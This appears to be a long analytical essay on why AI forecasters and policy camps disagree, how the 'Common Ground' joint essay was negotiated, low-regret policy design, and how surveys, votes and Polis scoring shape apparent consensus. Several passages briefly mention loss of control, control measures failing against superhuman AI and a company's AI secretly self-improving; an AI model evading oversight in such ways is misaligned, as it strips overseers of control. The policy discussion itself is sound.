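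The *AI 2027* team puts much more weight on the first stage. One of its members, Scott Alexander, considers self-improving AI a central point of disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it. They reply that self-improvement can't overcome obstacles outside the AI system. So the same evidence can change one side's forecast without changing the other's. The *AI 2027* team uses METR's measurements to estimate when AI will take over coding, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of those measurements and still expect slow change. Combining parts of the two accounts risks what they call an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

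Their argument rules out some compromises but not all. A person who can't decide between the accounts can give each a probability without blending them. The institute's expert panel did something like this. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture, and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. Most of the attendees who placed pins on the board at The Curve chose the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set without the other. Someone can hold a middle position without contradiction by expecting businesses to adopt AI slowly but fearing that a laboratory could lose control of it.

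### Values: delay against risk

Rinehart argues for accepting more risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that caution has value because it keeps future options open. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added that a society gives up returns while it waits. Rinehart concludes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should be willing to bear "even large existential risks".

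People who agree on the risk from advanced AI can still disagree about whether to build it, depending on whether they count future generations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a 10-year jump in life expectancy among the benefits of rapid progress. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that building advanced AI would add 10 years for everyone who survives but carries a one-time risk *p* of killing everyone. Each person can then expect 50 × (1 − *p*) more years with AI and 40 without it. Someone who counts only the years of people now living should accept any risk below 20%, while someone who also counts the generations who would never be born should refuse nearly any risk.

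These two people agree on every forecast, so better evidence about AI won't reconcile them. They might still agree to wait if ten years of research would remove most of the danger. Most people alive today would still get the extra years, though those who died during the wait would not.

Researchers' opinions about how fast to develop AI reflect both their values and their forecasts. In a 2025 survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favored doing so. The figures seem to come from a study by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 4% of the researchers contacted replied. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping work on frontier AI. The questions differed, so the two results don't prove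 that opinion has shifted. They also don't show whether respondents who want to slow down expect a high risk or simply tolerate less of it.

### Trust: who would misuse power

People who agree that AI could be very dangerous can still disagree about who should have it, as they do over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those who mainly fear terrorists will want a few supervised companies to keep the most capable models to themselves, while those who mainly fear the companies, or the government supervising them, will want many people to have copies. Some of Rinehart's safety-minded contacts think open release increases existential risk, and others think it could be a useful corrective.

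Part of this dispute is factual. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* points out that wide distribution is safer if AI helps defenders more than attackers. But even if that were settled, people would disagree about whether an institution with so much power would stay honest. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Someone who considered those models dangerous might welcome the order, or worry about a government that can cut off most of the world. That worry has some basis. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

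Companies face similar distrust, sometimes from their own staff. A departing employee said AI companies are "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Boosters may worry instead about regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules meant to govern them. This kind of distrust is hard to argue away because someone who thinks a company is lying won't be reassured by its own safety report.

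### Priority: the quarrel between ethics and safety researchers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry but thought the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harm AI was already doing.

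*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that AI ethics and safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers accuse the safety community of being a narrow, privileged group that assigns probabilities to catastrophe without evidence. They also say it draws money and attention away from people whom algorithms already hurt, and helps companies advertise their products as enormously powerful. Safety researchers answer that their critics dismiss catastrophic risks without sound arguments and insult them instead of engaging. They say that if uncontrollable AI is coming, working only on bias is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The paper omits some references to protect individuals.

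They found four underlying differences between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers think AI beyond human control will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers consider the odds negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also tend to differ. Safety work mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics work prioritizes those who are already worst off. The two communities also grew out of different academic disciplines, which can lead them to talk past each other. Finally, ethics researchers have more faith that developers can address the harms that concern them, even though social problems are harder to fix than technical ones. Even a perfect forecast would therefore leave some of these disagreements unresolved.

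Still, Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposing camps false. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, and both communities support regulation and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. There are also more than two groups, and in a 2024 conference abstract Bristow and colleagues make the same argument about accelerationists and their more cautious opponents. Safety experts also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that, of 17 experts interviewed, seven accepted to some degree the standard story of AI seizing power and two explicitly rejected it. The others may not have given an opinion, since not every subject came up in every interview. Some of the interviewees also considered campaigning for a pause a mistake.

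Critics reply that talk of overlapping views hides who has the power and the money. As Bristow and colleagues summarize it, the safety community has been better organized, better at placing sympathetic people in influential jobs and more successful at framing how governments respond. Some people who raised concerns about algorithmic harm suffered professionally for it, often at companies that now invest heavily in safety. Some safety researchers dispute the imbalance in resources.

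The claim that views are plural is about what people believe, and the reply is about who gets heard, so they can both be true. A field can hold many views while a few donors and companies decide which ones reach ministers. Bristow and colleagues accept part of the reply. They say that talk of extinction benefits companies whether or not the danger is real, and they note that some ethics researchers want the safety side to admit this before cooperating. They think those who reject bridge-building altogether are a minority, but give no count.

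### What joint work can settle

Opponents can settle forecasts about things they can soon measure if they choose the test in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system for when agents cross important ability thresholds. This approach may be limited, since even the best near-term question in the structured debate would have removed only about a twentieth of the disagreement. Legislators will have to act on the long-term risk before the camps settle their disagreement about it.

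Joint work can also resolve some questions of trust and priority. Outside auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, though not how a future government will use its powers. Researchers can measure whether attention to extinction risk takes money from work on discrimination, and Bristow and colleagues cite attempts to do so. If it doesn't, a government can give the two problems to separate teams, as they recommend, without deciding which matters more.

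Disagreements about whose lives to count, or how much risk to accept, will remain after any such exercise. People can set them aside when their different values support the same policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of common ground more important than shared beliefs. People can also agree on policy when their forecasts differ widely. One of the skeptics in the 2023 debate saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

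## How opponents write a shared text

People with opposed views of AI can sign the same document if its wording avoids the questions that divide them. The best-documented case is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2025), an essay *Asterisk* published that November. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the two "normal technology" writers, wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. The essay lists eleven points of agreement, of which five are forecasts and six are about policy.

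### How the essay came about

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-door event that lasted a day and a half and included people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

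Carlini wrote a first draft based on conversations with the other five authors at the workshop, at The Curve and elsewhere. They then rewrote and edited it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Carlini had written neither of the original works, so neither side had to start from its opponents' text. Any of the six could refuse a sentence, so the essay could include only what they all accepted.

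AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* covers some of what the joint essay left out. In it, the *AI 2027* side rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including, as the critics describe it, the claim that nobody should prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. A legislator who read only the joint essay could easily underestimate how much its authors still disagree about preparing for distant dangers.

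In the workshop's own report, Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views fell into two groups that easily talked past each other. One group expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected an early plateau. Participants still broadly agreed that runaway acceleration is possible and that preparation should start now. The joint essay seems to show more agreement mainly because most of it concerns the next few years.

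### The wording that made agreement possible

The first two points are conditional. The authors agree that AI is a normal technology before "strong AGI", and that it won't be one if strong AGI arrives within a decade. By strong AGI they mean systems that learn, adapt, coordinate and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Stating the points conditionally lets the authors set aside their main dispute, which is how likely such systems are. Someone can accept both points whether they think the chance of strong AGI arriving by 2035 is 5% or 60%.

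The two sides expect different routes to strong AGI, since Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will develop it in a laboratory without long experience of the real world. The *AI 2027* side adds in a footnote that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which weakens the first point for the period when it would matter most.

The fifth point is that AI will be "(at least) as big a deal as the internet", which suits Narayanan and Kapoor. The words "at least" also allow for the view in *AI 2027* that AI will be more important than any technology ever developed.

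Other points are only claims that something is possible. The heading of the third is a prediction that most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, "will likely saturate soon", meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on them. The concrete version is weaker, because the authors think it only *possible* that by 2027 or 2028 AI will saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. If it doesn't, they can still say it was possible. Similarly, none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. That statement will remain true even if AI is booking flights perfectly by then.

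A time limit made part of the fourth point acceptable to everyone. All the authors think strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree to this easily because they don't expect it anytime soon. The *AI 2027* authors agree "only barely", with median dates of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Seven months earlier, when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, which would have made the statement hard to sign. The team's later forecasts moved slightly earlier again, so the timing of the shared text may have helped them agree.

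The seventh point also has a time limit, though the authors haven't agreed on what it is. The heading says that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems, but the text below it applies this only to current AIs. It gives data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions as examples. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors say it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe.

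The remaining five points are mostly recommendations that the two sides support for different reasons. Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

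Both sides also want transparency and outside audits, more technical expertise in government, and the spread of AI through the economy. They want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself without the public knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, so they can support disclosure without believing in the scenario that makes it urgent for their co-authors.

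None of the eleven points is about discrimination or surveillance, perhaps because of who wrote the essay and because it came from a workshop on automated research. No accelerationist helped write it, so it isn't evidence that accelerationists would accept mandatory audits.

### The forecasts after a year

By December 2026 the benchmark forecast looked likely to come true, because AI had largely solved many of the tests that were hard when the essay appeared. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models clearly beat humans with a fixed amount of time at making AI training faster. Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with their co-authors about what such results mean. They think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another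 50 years.

Both sides agreed that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to "independently discover new science". That forecast now looks doubtful too, and whether it is already wrong depends partly on how much people contributed to the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

| 2026 result | What people contributed |
|---|---|
| Bound on the zeros of the zeta function (August) | A non-mathematician set a harder task and sent encouragement |
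| Hundreds of open problems (October) | OpenAI chose the problems; most results needed one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | A mathematician chose the approach and guided the work until near the end |

The August result involved the least guidance. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function that determine the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis, and his messages were mostly along the lines of "keep going". Claude's first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical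 checks and reviewed one another's work.

Claude built on earlier papers by human mathematicians, but human mathematicians do that too. It also proved something Sumner hadn't asked for, so Sumner didn't even choose the question it answered. The essay had claimed that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". It didn't define a long period, but a day and a half of research with no mathematical help is some evidence against that claim too.

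OpenAI announced the October results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and credited them to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the total at 372 out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, with 63% of the 372 fully solved. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That suggests little guidance, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts contained hints.

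In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, which shows that the human contribution was large. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. Near the end, he said, Claude "far outpaced me". For instance, Claude made a suggestion about the length of a chain of steps in the argument, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians most. Computer programs checked all 17 million lines of the proof, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

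The Riemann proof was therefore a collaboration, but the August result fits any ordinary meaning of "independently". If mathematics counts as science, the forecast had failed more than two years before its date. Someone who restricts "science" to experimental work could still defend the forecast, since many fields depend on slow trial and error. Toner and colleagues give this as one reason that skill at AI research may not transfer quickly to other subjects. But AI research is itself partly experimental, and the evidence there also counts against the forecast. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in a project that involved proposing and testing hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

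Opponents who agree on a forecast can both be wrong. When Kokotajlo and Narayanan accept the same forecast, neither side's bias fully explains it, but they were working from much the same public information in 2025. Other forecasters did no better on mathematics. Williams notes that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems by the end of 2026. These problems are a short list of famous questions with million-dollar prizes, including the Riemann hypothesis.

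The policy points don't depend on this forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor supported watching AI companies' internal research when they expected slower progress, and faster progress, if anything, strengthens the case for it.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorised", meaning that people agree on what to do but for different reasons. Suppose two judges rule that a factory must pay for poisoning a river. One wants to deter other polluters, and the other thinks the victims deserve compensation. They can sign the same ruling without deciding which theory of law is correct. On a larger scale, countries with very different political philosophies accepted the same list of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

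Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who research AI policy, have proposed that people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its distant dangers agree on policies without first agreeing on the reasons for them. This approach suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute can't be settled soon. For example, one person may support rules against AI-generated disinformation to protect the next election, and another because a badly misinformed society would handle much more powerful AI badly.

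People can also dispute whether the problem is urgent. A booster who sees no emergency has little reason to set aside theoretical disagreements and sign. Stix and Maas acknowledge this and also warn against vague wording. Everyone can sign a statement like "Developers should act responsibly", but it gives officials nothing to enforce. A certification scheme with named tests is harder to agree on, but it would change what companies do.

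A more serious objection is that the agreement can break as soon as a concrete choice depends on why each person agreed. Suppose the auditors proposed in the essay have time to examine only one system. Someone who fears losing control of AI would send them to the unreleased model a company uses for its own research. Someone who fears unreliable products would send them to the model hospitals are already using. Both support audits, but that doesn't settle where the auditors should go. The same thing would happen if they had to divide a research budget between alignment and other kinds of control.

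The reply is that they would still have auditors. An argument about which system to inspect first is smaller and easier to revisit than one about whether anyone may inspect at all. The approach also has precedents in arms control. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems continued to agree closely on concrete policy goals, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

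This reply works well for measures that keep later choices open, such as collecting information or hiring experts, but badly for a rule that forces a company to stop training a model above some level of ability. A person who expects catastrophe will want a low level and a person who expects a plateau will want a high one or none, so the choice of level depends on their reasons. New evidence may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues point out that when AI models have trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software that connects the model to the computer.

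### Agreement by design

Kapoor, Kokotajlo and their co-authors negotiated their agreement, with opponents writing and approving the text together. Like-minded writers can instead design an agreement by choosing policies they expect several camps to accept, and nobody from those camps has to sign.

In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) proposed policies that safety advocates and critics of AI's present harms could each support for their own reasons. The policies were more expertise in government, better measurement of AI systems, outside audits, incident tracking, disclosure rules and clear legal liability for harm. The 2025 essay contains versions of most of these but doesn't mention liability. That omission makes the essay easier for developers to accept, since liability could cost them far more than publishing a report.

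The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster innovation, has taken design further. Fist and colleagues wrote its August 2026 report on automated AI R&D after employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on the subject. One of them, Saif Khan, had also helped to organize or write up the CSET workshop. They looked for "low-regret" policies, which the government shouldn't regret even if the feared risks never appear. A policy had to meet five criteria:

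1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

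Each criterion addresses an objection that a particular group would probably raise. The second should reassure boosters, and the fifth should reassure people who fear regulatory capture. The third serves the same purpose as the joint essay's condition about strong AGI. Narayanan would not have to change any of his forecasts to accept a policy that meets it.

Fist and colleagues think 23 policies meet these criteria. The easiest to defend is probably more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. They want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. A competent testing office would help handle cyberattacks even if AI never automates its own research.

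*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also compromises on transparency. It recommends that companies publish how far they have automated their research, for example by comparing the computing power they use for AI-designed and human-designed experiments. This would be voluntary, while legal duties would cover how companies manage risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and specify how their models should behave. This gives boosters a shorter list of legal duties, but safety advocates have to rely on companies to volunteer some of the most useful numbers.

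Fist and colleagues try to make a slowdown more acceptable by attaching a condition to it. Experts would identify the kinds of automated AI R&D likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to making AI safer or spreading its existing benefits. Fist and colleagues hope this will help the camps compromise. Some camps disagree mainly about how far automation can go, and people who are sure AI will never pass a threshold give up nothing by agreeing to it.

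But this only works once somebody has chosen the thresholds. Fist and colleagues give examples, such as an AI that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system, but say these are illustrations, not proposals. They leave the hardest part of the negotiation to CAISI, which would develop the actual guidelines with input from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators.

### Who would still refuse

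The clearest opponents are people who don't want data centers near them. Fist and colleagues want Congress to create special industrial zones in communities that volunteer for them, with legally enforceable benefits such as school funding and guaranteed tax revenue. This is more than most towns are offered, but a payment to the school district may not be enough for a resident worried about noise or water. A supermajority of Americans told Gallup they oppose an AI data center in their area, and fourteen states are considering a moratorium on building them.

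Safety advocates who want frontier development to stop would also object to this recommendation, and to another that would expand the electricity supply for AI. They might support the money for CAISI and still think the package as a whole makes the danger worse. Accelerationists have the opposite complaint, because a government that builds the tools to slow AI down may use them, whatever the think tank intended.

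Many present-harms critics would object to the first criterion, because a biased hiring system can ruin a person's prospects without counting as the kind of serious and irreversible harm the report describes. They would agree with some of the report, though, since Fist and colleagues include concentrated corporate power among the serious risks.

The recommendations on China may also conflict with each other. The 23 recommendations include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more spying on Chinese AI companies, and joint US-Chinese guidelines for managing AI risks. Fist and colleagues argue that the US lead, which they put at only about eight months, provides leverage and time to manage the risks. But Chinese officials may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold their industry back. "Low-regret" here means low regret for someone who wants the United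 States to stay ahead and AI to spread quickly. Many people in Washington want both, but the criteria don't show that others should.

A designed agreement is therefore a prediction about what opponents will accept. It can be much more specific than a negotiated one because no opponent has a veto. The joint essay is less detailed, but Kapoor and Kokotajlo actually approved it.

### What each point commits its authors to

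Some of the eleven points would be much harder for the authors to back out of than others, although the numbered list doesn't show this. The table ranks the points by how embarrassing it would be to back out later, starting with the strongest commitment. The order in the middle is debatable.

| Agreed point | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Transparency, audits and whistleblower protection | Opposing any law that requires safety disclosures |
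| No control of critical systems by current AI | Letting today's AI run a data center on its own |
| No secret intelligence explosion | Defending a company that hides rapid progress |
| Strong AGI within a decade wouldn't be normal | Calling AI normal even after strong AGI arrives |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Its arrival in 2027 or 2028 |
| Alignment is unsolved | Relying on alignment as the only safeguard |
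| AI is normal before strong AGI | Sudden economic upheaval without strong AGI |
| Governments need more technical capacity | Opposing any increase in expertise |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | AI's having only minor effects |
| The spread of AI is generally good | Wanting AI kept out of most industries |
| AI may saturate today's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Almost nothing |

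Transparency comes first because the authors say what developers should have to do, and a legislator could quote them in support of a bill. They want legal requirements on safety measures, regular independent evaluations during and after training, and protection for outside researchers, but they don't say who would pay the auditors or what should happen when a model fails.

The point about strong AGI within a decade is unusual because one side makes most of the concession. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrived that soon, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Few people in this debate have said in advance what would make them give up their position.

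The point about government capacity ranks low because the authors name no agency or budget, and almost anyone can favor more expertise in principle. A legislator could test their support by asking whether they would back the $84 million for CAISI.

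## Votes, surveys and expert panels

A few hundred people can't approve every sentence of a joint text the way six authors can, so larger groups hold votes, answer surveys or leave the writing to a panel. Somebody has to decide whom to ask and how much agreement is enough, and those decisions can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes.

### The vote at Asilomar

According to the Future of Life Institute, the organizers of the 2017 Asilomar conference compiled a long list of opinions from existing reports and condensed it into draft principles, and small groups at the conference added several more before the 90% vote.

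A 90% threshold favors mild wording, as a unanimity rule does. If 15% of attendees would reject a strict version of a principle and 5% would reject a vaguer one, only the vaguer one can pass. The principle about the limits of future AI, which Yampolskiy and Weld supported for different reasons, begins "There being no consensus". The threshold also excludes principles with 70% or 80% support. A legislator might learn more from those, since they would show where the serious disputes were.

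The 90% figure covers only the people who attended, but the California Legislature quoted all 23 principles in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The resolution credits them to "AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists, and philosophers". It doesn't mention industry in that description, although the organizers had invited leaders from industry and academia. Blue and Hogan, two Canadian scholars, call for more critical scrutiny of the principles. They point out that the Asilomar model, which began in biotechnology, has a reputation for promoting expert consensus and containing public controversy. Containing controversy puts people who weren't invited at a disadvantage, because it can close a debate before they have joined it.

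### What 98% meant in the GovAI survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the highest agreement figures in AI policy. In April and May 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied. The median respondent took 11 minutes to answer questions about 50 practices. About 98% supported outside audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Average support across all 50 practices was 85.2%.

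A response rate of 55% is high for a survey of AI experts, but 41 of the people invited did not reply. Of the 51 who did, 50 (98%) supported audits, so support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 54%, if all 41 were opposed, to 99%, if all were in favor. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because few people in this circle objected to audits, but the replies alone don't prove it.

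The choice of the 92 experts matters more. Schuett and colleagues picked them for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that the list was probably biased towards experts they knew. Of those who replied, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. The survey didn't set out to include boosters or present-harms critics, so the 98% figure reflects the views of one professional community.

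Like the joint essay by Kapoor, Kokotajlo and their co-authors, the survey mentioned audits without settling the details. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract statements raised the level of agreement, but they regard this as "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of popular practices later. Starting with abstract statements is sensible, as long as nobody assumes that people who support a principle will also support the eventual rule.

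Company employees agreed with the list more than the others did. This table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Practice | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Letting other labs scrutinize a company's work | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Telling affected parties before deployment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
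| Telling a government before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

One possible explanation is that many of the statements described things the companies already did or had announced, so endorsing them required little change. Company employees were less supportive of warning a government before releasing a powerful model, which would have given outsiders some power over the timing. But the groups were small, and none of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant. Giving the three sectors equal weight would raise average support for warning governments only from about 0.9 to 1.0. The mix of sectors in this survey made little difference, at least compared with the decision to ask only specialists in AGI safety and governance.

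### Newer studies and the people who didn't answer

Some later studies use the Delphi method, in which experts rate items anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then rate the items again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study of 24 risks from AI, run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries.

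The experts' answers counted as consensus only if at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. Answers about a group's vulnerability to a risk met this test 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that gap may come from the test itself. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, at least half of the experts must have answered 5 already, so reaching 60% is fairly easy. If the median is 3, far fewer than half may have answered 3. (The other condition works in the opposite direction, since answers of 2, 3 and 4 are all within a point of 3.)

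The study's best-known result is a set of averages rather than a consensus. Saeri and colleagues report that experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as usual. An average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that half said 20% and half said zero, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes. "Catastrophe" also covered either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so one expert might have been thinking of a pandemic and another of fraud.

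The experts didn't agree on priorities either. When each chose the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through channels they could track, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The overall response rate cannot be calculated because the other participants came through routes such as a public sign-up form, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Of the participants, 79% were from Europe or North America. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. This makes their ratings better informed but could also inflate them, because people who have spent years working on a risk are unlikely to consider it trivial.

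A smaller European study has a clearer gap in industry representation. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 experts on EU AI policy in 2024, and 29 (14%) took part. Only two of the 22 people in the first round were from industry, and one of the 19 in the second. The study counted agreement above 80% as a high level of consensus. With 22 people voting, a statement could reach 91% even if both industry participants rejected it. The experts agreed that whether European AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on technical details. They may well be right, but the companies that would face the enforcement had almost no say in that conclusion.

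Ojanen and colleagues were more interested in where people disagreed than in consensus. They found that experts tended to think the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens a larger role, were less likely to happen. A single yes-or-no vote on citizen panels would not have shown this.

### The same opinions in two panels

Suppose that 100% of safety advocates accept an item, along with 90% of policy researchers, 90% of engineers and 50% of boosters. For simplicity, each person belongs to only one group, although a real engineer could also be a booster. Two organizers each invite 200 people:

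| Group | Share who agree | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | 100% | 80 of 80 | 50 of 50 |
| Policy researchers | 90% | 54 of 60 | 45 of 50 |
| Engineers | 90% | 36 of 40 | 45 of 50 |
| Boosters | 50% | 10 of 20 | 25 of 50 |
| Total | | 180 of 200 (90%) | 165 of 200 (82.5%) |

Under a 90% rule like Asilomar's, the item passes in the first panel and fails in the second, though opinion within each group is the same in both. Replacing one safety advocate in the first panel with a booster who disagrees would leave 179 votes in favor, or 89.5%, and the item would fail there too.

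The first panel gives a better idea of what the field thinks if boosters really make up a tenth of it. The second is better for finding out whether each camp would accept the item, because it gives the camps equal weight. Standards bodies would look at the objectors instead of the total, so the boosters who disagree might block the item in either panel if they kept objecting and counted as an important interest.

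### The Polis measure

Polis is software for large public consultations, best known for its use in Taiwan's debate over how to regulate Uber. Participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can add their own. Anthropic has used it with about a thousand American adults to draft a foundational document for language models.

Polis doesn't rank statements by total votes. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, it estimates each group's agreement rate as

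(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the rates of all the groups together. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the rate. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme figure. If only two people in a group have voted and both agree, for example, the group's rate is 3/4 instead of 100%.

The item in the example scores 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 in both panels before this smoothing, and 0.386 and 0.384 after it. The number of people from each camp therefore barely affects the score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the nonprofit behind Polis, describes the purpose as preventing a tyranny of the majority. Even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

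The score has no natural pass mark, though, because it falls as the number of groups rises. An item with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.41 with four. The second score is almost the same as the 0.405 in the example, where half the boosters disagreed, and a policymaker would probably want to tell the two cases apart. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest agreement rate in any group, which would give 0.8 for the evenly supported item and 0.5 for the one that splits the boosters.

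Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also favor lopsided support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that 60% of participants approve, with 70% of participants in one group and 30% in another. If both groups approve it at the same rate, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger group approves it, it scores 1 × 0.43 = 0.43. So Polis would rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that has a majority in both.

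#### Where the groups come from

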